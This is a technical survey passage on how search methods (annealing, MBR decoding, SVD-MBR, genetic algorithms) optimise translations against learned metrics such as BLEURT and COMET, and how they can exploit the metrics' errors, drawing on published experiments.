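From each text, consider every route of edits to a top-scoring text, and choose the route that requires the smallest drop below the starting score. Let d\* be the largest drop that any starting text needs. Among the five drafts, d\* is 0.04, because a search at B has to go down to C, while the other drafts can reach E without falling below their own scores. If T(t) is the temperature at step t and falls towards zero, the probability of holding a top-scoring text tends to 1 if and only if

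Σ exp(−d\*/T(t)) = ∞.

Each term is roughly the chance of escaping from the deepest trap in one attempt at step t. If the sum is infinite, the search escapes as often as necessary. If it is finite, the search eventually stops escaping and may be left in a trap.

For the schedule T(t) = d/log t, each term equals t^(−d\*/d). Their sum is infinite exactly when d is at least d\*, so the schedule succeeds for any such d. Under geometric cooling, the terms shrink so fast that their sum is always finite, so the theorem does not guarantee that it succeeds.

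Logarithmic cooling is extremely slow. With d = 0.04, T falls to 0.01 after about 55 steps but takes about 485 million steps to reach 0.002. The lower temperature matters because a search held at temperature T for long enough visits texts in proportion to exp(score/T), if it proposes each edit and its reverse equally often. A text that scores 0.01 above another is only 2.7 times as likely to be the current one at T = 0.01, but about 148 times as likely at T = 0.002.

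Real searches are far shorter. LLMRefine stops after at most ten rounds, and Mou's methods use several hundred proposals. Nobody knows d\* for a real sentence under a learned metric, because calculating it would require scoring every text on the possible routes. A language model that proposes edits may also be unable to undo some of them, which would break the assumption that every text is reachable. Pan and colleagues define the best prompt as the best one reachable from the starting prompt, which can be well below the best one that exists.

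Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis describe annealing's long-run guarantees as "largely irrelevant" in practice. The constants in them can exceed the number of possible solutions, so the analysis cannot show that annealing is better than checking every solution. For very long runs, a random walk that remembers its best solution has a better guarantee than annealing. They also found no convincing theoretical reason to lower the temperature instead of holding it constant.

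Their review of experiments is more encouraging, though mixed. On the travelling salesman problem, annealing consistently beat repeated hill climbing with simple edits, but consistently lost to the Lin–Kernighan method, which sets the size of each edit as it runs. This suggests that better edits may help more than a better acceptance rule, although editing a tour is very different from editing a sentence.

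A run that met every condition of the theorem could still produce a bad text, because the theorem guarantees only the highest score. Among the five drafts, E has the highest score but is the worst translation.

### Other ways past a local optimum

The oldest remedy is to restart hill climbing from different drafts and keep the highest-scoring result. A language model can easily write these drafts. Restarts work less well when a text has many separate problems. Suppose a sentence has ten phrases and hill climbing finds the best wording for each half the time, independently of the others. On average, only one restart in 1,024 will find the best wording for all ten.

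Annealing can fix one phrase without losing the others. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis describe a similar example by Hajek, with N identical, independent problems that have three options each. With a suitable temperature, annealing's expected running time grows only as a power of N, and annealing does better than restarts. BLEURT scores a sentence as a whole, so its phrases are not really independent, but the example shows why restarts may be a poor choice for long texts.

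Threshold accepting removes the randomness from the decision. The program accepts any candidate whose score is no more than a fixed margin below the current one. With a margin of 0.05, it would always accept the step from B to C and never the step from B to A. With a margin of 0.03, it would stay at B. *Threshold accepting* (1990), in which Dueck and Scheuer introduced the rule, reports better results than annealing on the travelling salesman problem and on the design of error-correcting codes. *Deterministic Annealing* describes a related rule, record-to-record travel, in which the record is the best solution so far. For text, the search would accept candidates that score close to the best text seen, so a series of small drops cannot take the search far below that score.

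A program can also accept every candidate, which is annealing at infinite temperature. The score then has no influence on the search path. The search can still improve a text if the proposals are good, for example when a language model corrects errors from an accurate list.

Other methods, such as genetic algorithms, keep a population of texts so that one stuck text does not end the search. Genetic algorithms also combine parts of different texts. Pan and colleagues expect population methods to explore more widely than annealing but to require more scoring. Another of their methods, tabu search, keeps a list of recent candidates that the program may not revisit.

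None of these methods gives the program new information about quality. If hill climbing restarts from one of the five drafts at random and tries a random neighbour first, it ends at E half the time. With three restarts, it reaches E at least once in seven cases out of eight, and the program returns E because it has the highest score.

### What annealing does to the five drafts

To work out how often annealing would return each draft, suppose the search starts at B with a constant temperature of 0.05 and returns the highest-scoring draft it has seen. At each step it proposes the draft above or the draft below with equal probability. If there is no draft in the chosen direction, it stays where it is.

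The search takes about 12 proposals on average to reach D from B, or about 220 at T = 0.01. From D, it needs only about two more to find E. Moving from D to E raises the score, so hill climbing would make the same move if it ever reached D.

After ten proposals at T = 0.05, the program returns B about 42 per cent of the time, D about 10 per cent and E about 47 per cent. The average true quality is 0.52, well below the 0.70 that hill climbing gets by staying at B. The average rises to 0.71 after two proposals, then falls as more searches find E.

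The next table compares this with a corrected metric that scores E at its true quality of 0.30 and leaves the other scores unchanged. Each entry is the true quality of the returned draft, averaged over runs when the result can vary between them.

| Search from B | E scores 0.90 | E scores 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Annealing, 10 proposals | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Annealing, no limit | 0.30 | 0.82 |

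Hill climbing gets stuck before it reaches E, so correcting the metric doesn't change its result. In the first column, getting stuck happens to protect the translation from the metric's error. Annealing helps when the metric is right about E and does harm when it is wrong. Accepting worse candidates can therefore correct a failure of the search, but not an error in the metric.

The size of the harm depends on the invented numbers. If E were ten edits beyond D, a short search would usually stop before finding it. If the metric overrated E only slightly, finding it would do little harm.

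A metric can also underrate a good text, and hill climbing will reject it. Annealing may accept the text and move from it to a better one that the metric scores correctly. But if the underrated text is the best one available, a program that returns the highest-scoring text will still discard it.

### Search errors and metric errors

Machine translation researchers have long distinguished search errors from model errors. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, defines a search error as a failure to find the highest-scoring translation, and a model error as a worse translation scoring higher than a better one. The score in that research is the probability that the translation model assigns to a text. When the score comes from a learned metric instead, the equivalent of a model error is a metric error.

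*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) provides the clearest evidence that search errors can protect quality. Translation programs normally use beam search, which builds a translation word by word and keeps a fixed number of the most promising partial versions. Stahlberg and Byrne developed an exact method that always finds the model's most probable translation, and ran it on a full English–German test set.

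Beam search missed the model's most probable translation for most sentences, even when it kept 100 partial versions. For more than half of the sentences, that translation was empty. Stahlberg and Byrne traced this to a bias towards short outputs and concluded that the model needed "just the right amount of beam search errors" to work. The 2019 survey reports a consistent result for another English–German model, whose BLEU score was highest with ten partial versions and fell with more, as the translations became too short.

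A stronger search does not always expose a failure like this. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (2021) examined models that produce inflected forms of words, such as "walked" from "walk". The empty output was the most probable only in extreme cases, such as models trained on fewer than 100 examples. The paper presents this as evidence against the view that neural models are inherently unsuited to generating language.

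Better training can also reduce both kinds of error. *Jam or Cream First?* (2022) tested SCONES, a training method with an adjustable setting α. With ordinary training, beam search missed the most probable translation for about 20 per cent of German–English sentences, even when it kept very many partial translations. A small α reduced these misses and improved the most probable translation, but it did not always give the best BLEU score.

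These experiments show that a stuck search can protect quality, but not how often it would do so with BLEURT. BLEURT would probably not prefer an empty text, since it compares the candidate with a reference and its training data included shortened sentences. The texts it overrates are likely to have less obvious errors, such as a missing negation in a fluent sentence, which a person checking the output could more easily miss.

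The objective in Mou's search programs multiplies scores for fluency, similarity of meaning and the needs of the task. According to Mou, it agrees with quality across many texts but may be wrong for individual sentences. Training a language model on the search's outputs raised the result for paraphrases from 14.52 to 17.48 on iBLEU, which rewards word overlap with a reference and penalises overlap with the input. Mou attributes this to the model learning what the outputs had in common and smoothing out the errors on single sentences. If so, some of the errors came from the objective, and a longer search would not have fixed them. However, this is indirect evidence about quality because iBLEU measures word overlap.

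A researcher can check whether the search or the metric is at fault by scoring a better text. Suppose a person corrects the search's output, and other raters agree that the correction is an improvement. If the metric scores the corrected text higher, the search failed to find it, and different edits, restarts or a higher temperature might help. If the metric scores it lower, a stronger search with the same metric would only move further away from it. For BLEURT, the corrected text should not be the reference itself, because BLEURT will give an identical copy a high score whether or not it can judge other good translations.

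## Choosing from a fixed pool of candidates with BLEURT

A program that generates a fixed number of candidates and scores all of them cannot get stuck in a local optimum, because it doesn't search by moving from one text to another. If it returns a bad translation, either the metric scored that translation too highly or the pool contained nothing better. This makes fixed pools useful for finding the metric's errors. For BLEURT, most of the evidence comes from minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which replaces the human reference with other outputs of the same translation model.

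### How MBR decoding works

Ideally, a program would compare each candidate with every translation that a competent person might write, weighted by how likely people are to write it. Nobody knows those probabilities, so the program draws samples from the translation model and uses them as pseudo-references. If H is the set of candidates, R is the set of pseudo-references and u(h, r) is the metric's score for candidate h against pseudo-reference r, MBR chooses

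h\* = argmax over h in H of (1/|R|) Σ u(h, r), summed over all r in R.

The same samples usually serve as both H and R. The "risk" in the name is the expected loss from choosing a candidate, and minimising it is equivalent to maximising the expected score.

Suppose the source sentence says that a committee turned down a plan, and the model produces three translations:

- A: The committee rejected the plan.
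- B: The panel turned down the proposal.
- C: The committee approved the plan.

The scores below are invented. Each row is a candidate and each column a pseudo-reference.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.787 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.730 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.673 |

A wins because it resembles both of the others, in meaning or in wording. C means the opposite of the source and scores well only against itself.

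If the model produces C twice, the second copy adds another column. A's average becomes (0.96 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.60)/4 = 0.740, and C's becomes (0.62 + 0.44 + 0.96 + 0.96)/4 = 0.745. The program now returns C, the wrong translation, even though each pairwise score is reasonable. MBR therefore works only if the model doesn't repeat the same mistake too often.

### Expert ratings of BLEURT's choices

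Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) were the first to use BLEURT in this way, in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*. They drew 1,000 sample translations for each sentence of a news test set, between English and German in both directions. For comparison, they also ran ordinary beam search and MBR with BLEU, chrF or YiSi, a metric that compares words by their vectors and does not learn from human ratings. Nine professional translators then marked the errors under MQM, so lower scores are better in the last column.

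| English–German output | BLEU | BLEURT v0.2 | Log-probability | MQM error points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | −11.5 | 2.030 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | −11.2 | 1.855 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | −13.2 | 2.139 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | −11.4 | 2.445 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 29.2 | 77.1 | −18.7 | 1.571 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | −24.4 | 1.661 |
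| Second human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | −38.0 | 0.388 |

Both versions of BLEURT chose translations with significantly fewer error points than beam search did. The newer version cut them by 18 per cent. Major errors in which a term did not suit its context fell from 151 to 98, and major omissions from 18 to 7. From German to English, the newer version reduced error points from 0.345 to 0.272, but the difference was not statistically significant.

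BLEU fell by almost nine points while the experts' ratings improved. Anyone who had used BLEU as the held-out metric would have concluded that BLEURT had damaged the translations. BLEU probably fell because BLEURT's choices used different words. Compared with beam search's outputs using BLEU, BLEURT v0.2's choices scored 39.8, while those of MBR with BLEU scored 77.0.

The translation model also gave BLEURT's choices much lower probabilities than beam search's, about 400,000 times lower if the log-probabilities use natural logarithms. Freitag and colleagues give a German example in which an outbreak came "mit Ansage", meaning that people could see it coming. Beam search translated this word for word as "with announcement". Two human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue", and the model gave these far lower probabilities.

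The last two rows of the table are less encouraging. BLEURT v0.2 correctly scored the second human translation above beam search, by 75.6 to 71.6. It then scored its own MBR choices at 79.0, well above the human translation, although the experts found more than four times as many error points in them. So BLEURT was right that its choices were better than beam search's and wrong that they were better than the human translator's. Selecting for the metric's errors along with quality would produce this result. (All these scores use a single reference, which may have put a second translator with different wording at a disadvantage. But beam search faced the same reference, and there BLEURT got the order right.)

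The German–English data cannot be used to check this, because its human translation contained critical errors and the experts rated it below every machine output.

### Pseudo-references as a substitute for human ones

BLEURT was trained on comparisons with human references, and many samples from a translation model are much worse than those references. Version 0.2 is partly prepared for such samples because its training data included pairs of unrelated sentences, which made its scores for very bad translations more accurate.

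To measure the effect of replacing a human reference with pseudo-references, Freitag and colleagues selected candidates by their BLEURT score against one translator's reference, then scored those candidates against another translator's. They averaged 0.774, while the candidates MBR selected without either reference averaged 0.789 against the same second reference. A thousand pseudo-references of uneven quality were apparently a better guide to BLEURT's score than one human reference, which ties the selection to one translator's wording.

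When BLEURT compared all 1,000 candidates with a real reference, the median rank of MBR's choice was 8th, while that of beam search's translation was 181st. This is good evidence that pseudo-references can replace human ones when the goal is a high BLEURT score. Only the human ratings are evidence of whether a high BLEURT score means a good translation.

### How the pool changes the result

Freitag and colleagues repeated the English–German experiment with a translation model about a quarter of the size. Professional translators rated the results on a simpler scale from 0 to 6, where higher is better.

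| Translation model | Method | BLEURT v0.2 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 375 million parameters | Beam search | 71.6 | 4.47 |
| 375 million parameters | MBR with BLEURT | 79.0 | 4.67 |
| 93 million parameters | Beam search | 69.7 | 4.31 |
| 93 million parameters | MBR with BLEURT | 70.5 | 3.55 |

With the small model, BLEURT's score rose slightly while the human rating fell by three quarters of a point. This is over-optimisation, and it happened with the same metric and method that had worked for the larger model. Beam search's output was only a little worse with the small model, so its quality was little help in predicting the fall in human rating.

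When the candidates came from the large model and the pseudo-references from the small one, BLEURT reached 76.2, compared with only 73.0 when the models were swapped. Poor candidates therefore lowered the BLEURT score more than poor pseudo-references did. People did not rate the mixed versions, so this comparison rests on BLEURT alone.

Model size alone can't explain this, though. In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), human raters consistently scored translations chosen by MBR with COMET above the baseline, especially when the translation model was small. That study used a different metric and different models, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but a developer would have to test each combination of metric and model.

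By BLEURT's score, MBR overtook beam search with only 8 randomly chosen candidates when translating into German and 13 when translating into English. With 1,000 candidates and as many pseudo-references, MBR requires a million BLEURT scores for every sentence. When translating into German, using all the candidates but only five pseudo-references reduced this to 5,000 scores and still gave a large improvement over beam search. Choosing a smaller pool at random worked better than keeping the candidates with the highest probability under the translation model.

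BLEURT's score was still rising at 1,000 candidates, and the researchers expected larger pools to raise it further, but they did not collect human ratings at different pool sizes. If quality peaks and then falls as the pool grows, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models, nobody knows at what pool size this happens with BLEURT.

*Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (2023) has a related gap. It compares ways of drawing the samples and favours epsilon sampling, which never picks a token whose probability is below a small threshold. Human ratings of every setting would have cost too much, so the researchers used BLEURT to choose which ones professional translators would see, and would have missed any that it wrongly scored low.

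### The same pool without pseudo-references

Quality estimation (QE) would take much less compute than MBR, because it scores each candidate only once, by comparing it with the source. Freitag and colleagues tried it on the large model's 1,000 English–German samples, using two versions of COMET-QE that had done best in recent evaluations.

Each quality estimation (QE) metric gave its own choices much higher scores than beam search's translations. But the translators rated the two metrics' choices lower, at 4.05 and 3.44, compared with 4.47 for beam search and 4.67 for MBR with BLEURT. Some of the chosen translations contained crucial errors, and some had nothing to do with the source.

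One proposed explanation is that pseudo-references act as a safeguard. A stray sample differs from nearly all the others, so its average score under MBR is low. A QE metric scores each sample alone, so one large error in a stray sample's favor can make it win. This is plausible, but the comparison changed both the metric and the method, so some of the difference may come from using COMET-QE instead of BLEURT.

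### Wrong numbers and names

Comparing candidates with each other helps only if the metric gives a lower score to a candidate that disagrees with the rest. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used MBR to find disagreements that COMET barely penalises. They drew 100 samples per sentence, used COMET to choose one, and read the results. One chosen translation gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left his band. Another misspelled President Tebboune's name as "Tebboene". COMET selected such translations even when most of the samples had the right number or name.

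They then scored how well the numbers in each translation matched those in the source, with 100 being a perfect match. An automatic comparison also flags harmless changes such as "3 pm" to "15:00", so they checked the mismatches by hand and counted the real errors.

| Method | Match, German–English | Match, English–German | Genuine errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | not counted |
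| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 4.4% |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 4.6% |
| MBR with COMET, 2020 version | 90.3 | 89.1 | 7.2% |
| MBR with COMET, 2021 version | 82.4 | 77.1 | 16.6% |

The 2021 version did far worse than the 2020 version, even though it was trained on detailed MQM ratings instead of single overall scores, so better human ratings evidently did not solve the problem.

To measure this insensitivity, Amrhein and Sennrich changed one detail in a human translation and recorded how far its MBR score fell. For German–English, replacing one digit in a number lowered the score by 0.024 points on average, while replacing one letter in an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.270. Readers can usually work out what a misspelt noun should be, but they have no way of noticing a wrong year. The scores of two good human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, so a translation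 with the wrong date could easily beat one with the right date if COMET scored its wording slightly higher.

Penalties grew when human references replaced the pseudo-references, but the penalty for a changed digit was still only about a tenth of the penalty for a changed letter. Poor pseudo-references therefore did not cause this gap.

Amrhein and Sennrich also tried to repair COMET by adding about 61,000 artificial examples with wrong numbers or names to its 640,000 training examples. They lowered the human rating of each artificial example by 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and the largest penalty worked best. COMET's score then dropped more for most number errors than for the equivalent errors in nouns, though still not for a single replaced digit. The match with the source rose to 92.7 for German–English and 90.2 for English–German, both still below MBR with BLEU. Adding more artificial examples did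 not help further. They suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers in nearly the same way, which may be hard to undo with later training.

COMET's average correlation with human rankings of translation systems changed by no more than 0.006 throughout, even though the penalty for a replaced digit grew more than tenfold in German–English. A standard evaluation would hardly have shown this increase. The invented flaw discussed earlier, which lowered the correlation only from 0.39 to 0.37, is therefore plausible.

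The experiment did not include BLEURT, but Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023), in *BLEU Meets COMET*, say that both BLEURT and COMET can be unreliable at detecting wrong numbers and names. They report that metrics penalise such errors more reliably when sentence-level features and word-level tags are added in training. BLEURT has the further disadvantage that it does not take the source as input, so it can check a number only against the pseudo-references.

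### Does BLEURT's score rise at the expense of others?

In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) argue that an inherent limitation of MBR is that it raises the score on the objective metric at the direct expense of scores on other metrics. They translated the 2,037 sentences of the 2022 WMT English–German test set with a model of 418 million parameters. They drew 256 candidates for each pool by epsilon sampling and varied the number of pseudo-references. The table shows how scores changed from those of the model's output without MBR when BLEURT was the objective metric.

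| Metric | Without MBR | 4 pseudo-references | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 53.8 | +5.4 | +7.2 | +7.4 |
| COMET | 75.1 | +1.2 | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| COMETKiwi | 74.1 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| BERTScore | 78.0 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| chrF | 50.4 | −1.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| BLEU | 23.2 | −2.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

BLEURT gained most, as the metric used for selection nearly always does. The raw gains are not directly comparable because scores vary more on some metrics than on others. Dividing each gain at 256 pseudo-references by that metric's standard deviation within a pool gives 0.87 for BLEURT, 0.24 for BERTScore, 0.21 for COMET and −0.15 for BLEU. About three quarters of BLEURT's gain therefore did not appear in the other neural metrics.

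The metrics other than BLEURT rose much less than BLEURT did, but their average on a common scale still increased by 0.34 standard deviations. All three of the other neural metrics improved, and only the two that count shared words or characters fell. BLEU's fall of 1.4 points is weak evidence of harm, because in Freitag and colleagues' study BLEU fell by 8.9 points while experts saw an improvement. The gap between BLEURT and the other metrics can fairly be called "overfitting", but BLEURT's gain came "at the direct expense" of only the word-overlap metrics.

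The improvement in COMET is weak evidence too. *MBR and QE Finetuning* (2023) points out that BLEURT and the 2020 version of COMET learned from the same human ratings, so they may make some of the same mistakes. COMETKiwi is a somewhat better check because it compares the translation with the source and does not use the pseudo-references. With COMET as the objective metric, COMETKiwi rose by 4.9 points instead of 1.2, probably partly because the two metrics are related.

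The effect of adding pseudo-references is also hard to explain by exploitation alone. With four pseudo-references, the average of the other metrics was 0.22 standard deviations below its level without MBR. With 32 it was 0.28 above, and with 256 it was 0.34 above. Soetedjo and colleagues acknowledge this improvement but say that a larger search space creates more opportunities to exploit the metric. Testing that claim would require more candidates, but their number stayed at 256 throughout the experiment. Adding pseudo-references only makes each candidate's average score more accurate.

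The pattern was similar for German–English, but the changes were smaller. BLEURT rose by 2.6 points, COMET by 1.0 and COMETKiwi by 0.9, while BLEU fell by 0.7. Two variants of MBR produced much the same result.

### Simplifying the score matrix

The repair proposed by Soetedjo and colleagues, SVD-MBR, works on the matrix of scores before averaging. They assume that real agreement among the translations forms a few broad patterns in the matrix, while the metric's errors appear as scattered irregularities. The program goes through four steps:

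1. It standardises the matrix M by subtracting the overall mean and dividing by the overall standard deviation. This leaves the ranking of candidates unchanged.
2. It applies singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of patterns, M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … Each pattern combines one number per candidate (u) with one number per pseudo-reference (v), and the sizes σ run from largest to smallest.
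3. It keeps the first k patterns and discards the others.
4. It averages each row of the simplified matrix and chooses the candidate with the highest average, as in ordinary MBR.

With k = 1, this amounts to a weighted average of the original scores, with the numbers in v₁ as weights (and all the signs reversed if the weights sum to less than zero). In the committee example, the weights are 0.34 for A, 0.65 for B and −0.68 for C. A candidate now loses points for resembling the mistranslation C, and the choice moves from A to B, which is also a correct translation. Real matrices have hundreds of columns, so no single pseudo-reference has this much influence.

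The next table compares SVD-MBR with ordinary MBR for English–German, using BLEURT as the objective metric and 256 pseudo-references. The last row gives the number of sentences for which the average of the other metrics went up or down.

| Change from ordinary MBR | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | −1.01 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| COMET | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| COMETKiwi | +0.16 | +0.17 | 0.00 |
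| BLEU | +0.56 | +0.17 | +0.12 |
| Sentences better / worse | 327 / 235 | 137 / 82 | 82 / 55 |

With k = 1, SVD-MBR lost a point of BLEURT and significantly improved the average of the other metrics, but BLEU was the only individual metric with a significant gain. BLEU tends to fall when BLEURT favors good but unusual wording, so some of the improvement may just be a return to more predictable wording. The result for k = 2 is more persuasive because COMET and COMETKiwi both improved significantly while BLEURT lost almost nothing. But these gains are tiny. COMET rose by 0.12 points, about one hundredth of a standard deviation, and 1,818 of the 2,037 sentences were unchanged.

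For German–English, with BLEURT as the objective metric and 256 pseudo-references, no value of k significantly improved the average of the other metrics. The method helped more for this language pair when BERTScore was the objective metric. For English–German, with BLEU as the objective metric, it slightly worsened the average of the other metrics at every k.

Soetedjo and colleagues say they left out human evaluation deliberately because they were studying overfitting, not trying to win human preference, and they mention MQM as future work. This is a serious omission for a method meant to stop a metric from misleading the search, because better agreement among automatic metrics could mean better translations or simply more conventional ones.

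The method is also poorly suited to removing errors that affect a candidate's scores against most pseudo-references rather than a scattered few. Suppose BLEURT does not penalize a dropped negation. It then scores the faulty candidate too highly against every pseudo-reference that contains the negation, so the candidate's whole row of scores is too high. Reweighting the pseudo-references does little to correct this if most of the weights have the same sign. COMET's insensitivity to numbers is an error of this kind.

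### Why a fixed pool limits the damage

MBR can only return a text that the translation model produced without using the metric. If the model produces a certain text with probability p, that text is in a pool of n samples with probability at most n × p, so MBR cannot choose it more often than that, whatever the metric's errors. Suppose a nonsensical text would get a perfect BLEURT score, but the model produces it only once in ten million samples. With 256 candidates, MBR would return it for fewer than 3 in 100,000 sentences. This limit does not apply to a search that repeatedly edits its own best text.

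A fixed pool offers little protection against common errors. If one sample in 100 has a wrong number, a pool of 256 has a 92 per cent chance of containing at least one such sample. The wrong years and misspelt names that COMET chose were ordinary mistakes of this sort, and many of the bad translations that BLEURT chose from the small model's samples presumably were too.

A fixed pool also limits how much a good metric can achieve. For each sentence in the WMT English–German set, Soetedjo and colleagues used the real reference to find the candidate with the highest BLEURT score. These candidates averaged 67.7, compared with 61.1 for MBR and 53.8 without it. MBR therefore achieved about half of the possible gain, and even a perfect prediction of BLEURT's score could not have raised the average above 67.7 without new candidates.

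## Evolutionary search and training against a metric

A program that chooses from a fixed pool can't return anything better than the best text in the pool. To do better, it has to produce new candidates, either by editing the translation model's outputs or by retraining the model to generate different ones. Both methods can produce texts that the original model would almost never have generated, and the metric's errors are likely to be larger on those texts.

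### A genetic algorithm for translations

*Breeding Machine Translations* (Jon and Bojar, 2023) applies a genetic algorithm to Czech–English translation. The program treats each translation as a list of tokens, which act as genes. An empty slot follows every token, so the program can insert a word by filling a slot and delete a word by emptying one.

The translation model supplied 40 starting translations for each sentence, 20 from beam search and 20 from random sampling. The program copied each of them 50 times to make a population of 2,000, then ran 300 generations of these steps:

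1. It scores every candidate with the objective metric.
2. It compares each candidate with two others picked at random, and the highest-scoring of the three becomes a parent. This is tournament selection.
3. It pairs up the parents. In one pair out of ten it cuts both lists at the same random position and swaps everything after the cut, which is called crossover. Crossing "The committee rejected the plan" with "The panel turned down the proposal" after the second word gives "The committee turned down the proposal" and "The panel rejected the plan".
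4. It mutates the results, replacing each token with probability 1/l, where l is the number of positions in the list. Insertions and deletions are a tenth as likely.

About half of the positions are empty, so the program makes roughly one replacement for every two new candidates. The search therefore makes mostly small edits, with an occasional large change from crossover. At the end, the program returns the highest-scoring candidate.

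Like simulated annealing, tournament selection lets some worse texts survive. A text from the lower-scoring half of the population can win only if all three contestants come from that half, so that half supplies about one parent in eight. Jon and Bojar did not tune the tournament size or any other setting, so their results cannot show how much letting worse texts survive contributes.

The method takes a great deal of computation. It scores up to 600,000 candidates per sentence, compared with 40 when simply choosing among the starting translations. When the objective combined two versions of COMET, 150 sentences took five days on one graphics processor, or 48 minutes each. Jon and Bojar therefore tested only the first 150 sentences of the 2018 WMT test set.

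### What happened to the held-out metrics

The program had no human reference in the main experiment, so it scored candidates against the 40 starting translations, as in MBR decoding. The exception was when the objective was the reference-free version of COMET, which needs only the source. Jon and Bojar used BLEURT only as a held-out metric here, not as an objective. They also held out UniTE, a learned metric from 2022 that they considered the most trustworthy of their checks.

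The table compares the genetic algorithm with reranking, which picks the highest-scoring of the 40 starting translations without editing any of them. The last column gives the share of returned translations that were not among those 40.

| Method and objective | Reference-free COMET | COMET | BLEURT | UniTE | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's most probable translation | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.707 | 0.300 | 0% |
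| Reranking, reference-free COMET | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.714 | 0.327 | 0% |
| Genetic, reference-free COMET | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.602 | 0.032 | 99% |
| Reranking, COMET | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.719 | 0.341 | 0% |
| Genetic, COMET | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.712 | 0.336 | 49% |
| Reranking, three metrics | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.726 | 0.369 | 0% |
| Genetic, three metrics | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.717 | 0.395 | 70% |

Reranking with reference-free COMET raised both held-out metrics slightly. When the genetic algorithm optimized the same metric, using replacement words from the starting translations and a dictionary, the COMET score rose from 0.24 to 0.56, but UniTE fell almost to zero, BLEURT fell by a tenth of a point, and BLEU fell from 30.1 to 13.2. These figures come from a single run, but a second run that drew replacements from a full English word list gave nearly the same COMET score, 0.55, and an even lower UniTE score of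 −0.33. Optimizing this metric evidently does much more harm when a program can rewrite the sentence than when it only chooses among 40 candidates.

COMET with pseudo-references was a much more robust objective. The genetic algorithm raised its score slightly more than reranking did, but both held-out metrics ended marginally below their reranked values, so they showed no benefit from the extra computation.

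Word-overlap metrics were no safer as objectives. When the search optimized chrF, the UniTE score fell to 0.04. Optimizing BLEU changed little, and only 8 per cent of the returned translations were new. Jon and Bojar explain that a metric without access to the source rewards similarity to the other translations, so editing a candidate already close to the consensus does little to raise its score.

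Another experiment gave the search the true human reference, which COMET was designed to use. COMET then rose from 0.50 to 0.90, BLEURT from 0.707 to 0.779 and UniTE from 0.300 to 0.588. These gains may not reflect better output, because the held-out metrics compared the results with the same reference, and a search that simply copied its wording would raise all of them. However, matching the reference more closely did not always raise the other metrics. When the search had the reference and used chrF as the objective, chrF rose from 56.6 to 87.1 but UniTE fell to −0.08, because the program had matched the reference's character sequences without producing a good sentence.

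### A search for the metric's mistakes

Jon and Bojar then used the same algorithm deliberately to find flaws in the metrics. They let mutation insert any word from an English word list and gave the human reference to the metrics that could use one. They counted the sentences whose score rose above that of the best starting translation, and how many of these scored lower on UniTE. A change of 0.001 was enough to count.

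| Objective | Sentences that gained | Of these, sentences that lost on UniTE |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-free COMET | 148 of 150 | 142 |
| BLEU | 150 of 150 | 113 |
| COMET with the reference | 128 of 150 | 57 |

With reference-free COMET, the search nearly always succeeded and made the translation worse. One starting translation read "Model was killed by chef." The search changed it to "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier", which raised the objective from 0.28 to 0.64 and lowered UniTE from 0.70 to −1.22. In the published examples, the search often added rare adjectives and invented names, and usually dropped the punctuation.

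Using COMET with a reference produced similar but milder errors. One sentence had "accubation" instead of "accusation", and another gave the president of a civil rights organisation an extra first name. These errors are more worrying in practice than the earlier one about a molluscan stalker, because a hurried reader could miss them.

The two versions of COMET agree with human raters about equally well on ordinary, well-formed translations, so a developer who chose between them on that basis would not have seen the difference.

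Later work did use BLEURT as an objective. Jon (2024), in *Are We Losing Textual Diversity to Natural Language Processing?*, describes a version of the algorithm that also gives the held-out metric a small negative weight, so that the search favors texts on which the two metrics disagree. He reports that BLEURT seems to give high scores overwhelmingly to words that do not exist in the target language, which were in the word list as noise. This is an informal observation from examples, but it is the most direct evidence here on evolutionary search with BLEURT as an objective.

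Metrics can also score text too low. In *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, Huang and Baldwin altered words and characters in translations and compared the metrics' scores with human judgements. BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET all tended to penalise the damaged translations too heavily. A search cannot exploit this kind of error, but it may discard usable drafts because of it.

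### Combining several metrics

Using the sum of COMET, reference-free COMET and BLEU as the search objective gave the best UniTE score in the main experiment, 0.395 compared with 0.369 for reranking by the same sum. A text that exploits a flaw in one metric usually loses points on the others. UniTE scores were higher than with reranking for 43 per cent of the sentences and lower for 35 per cent.

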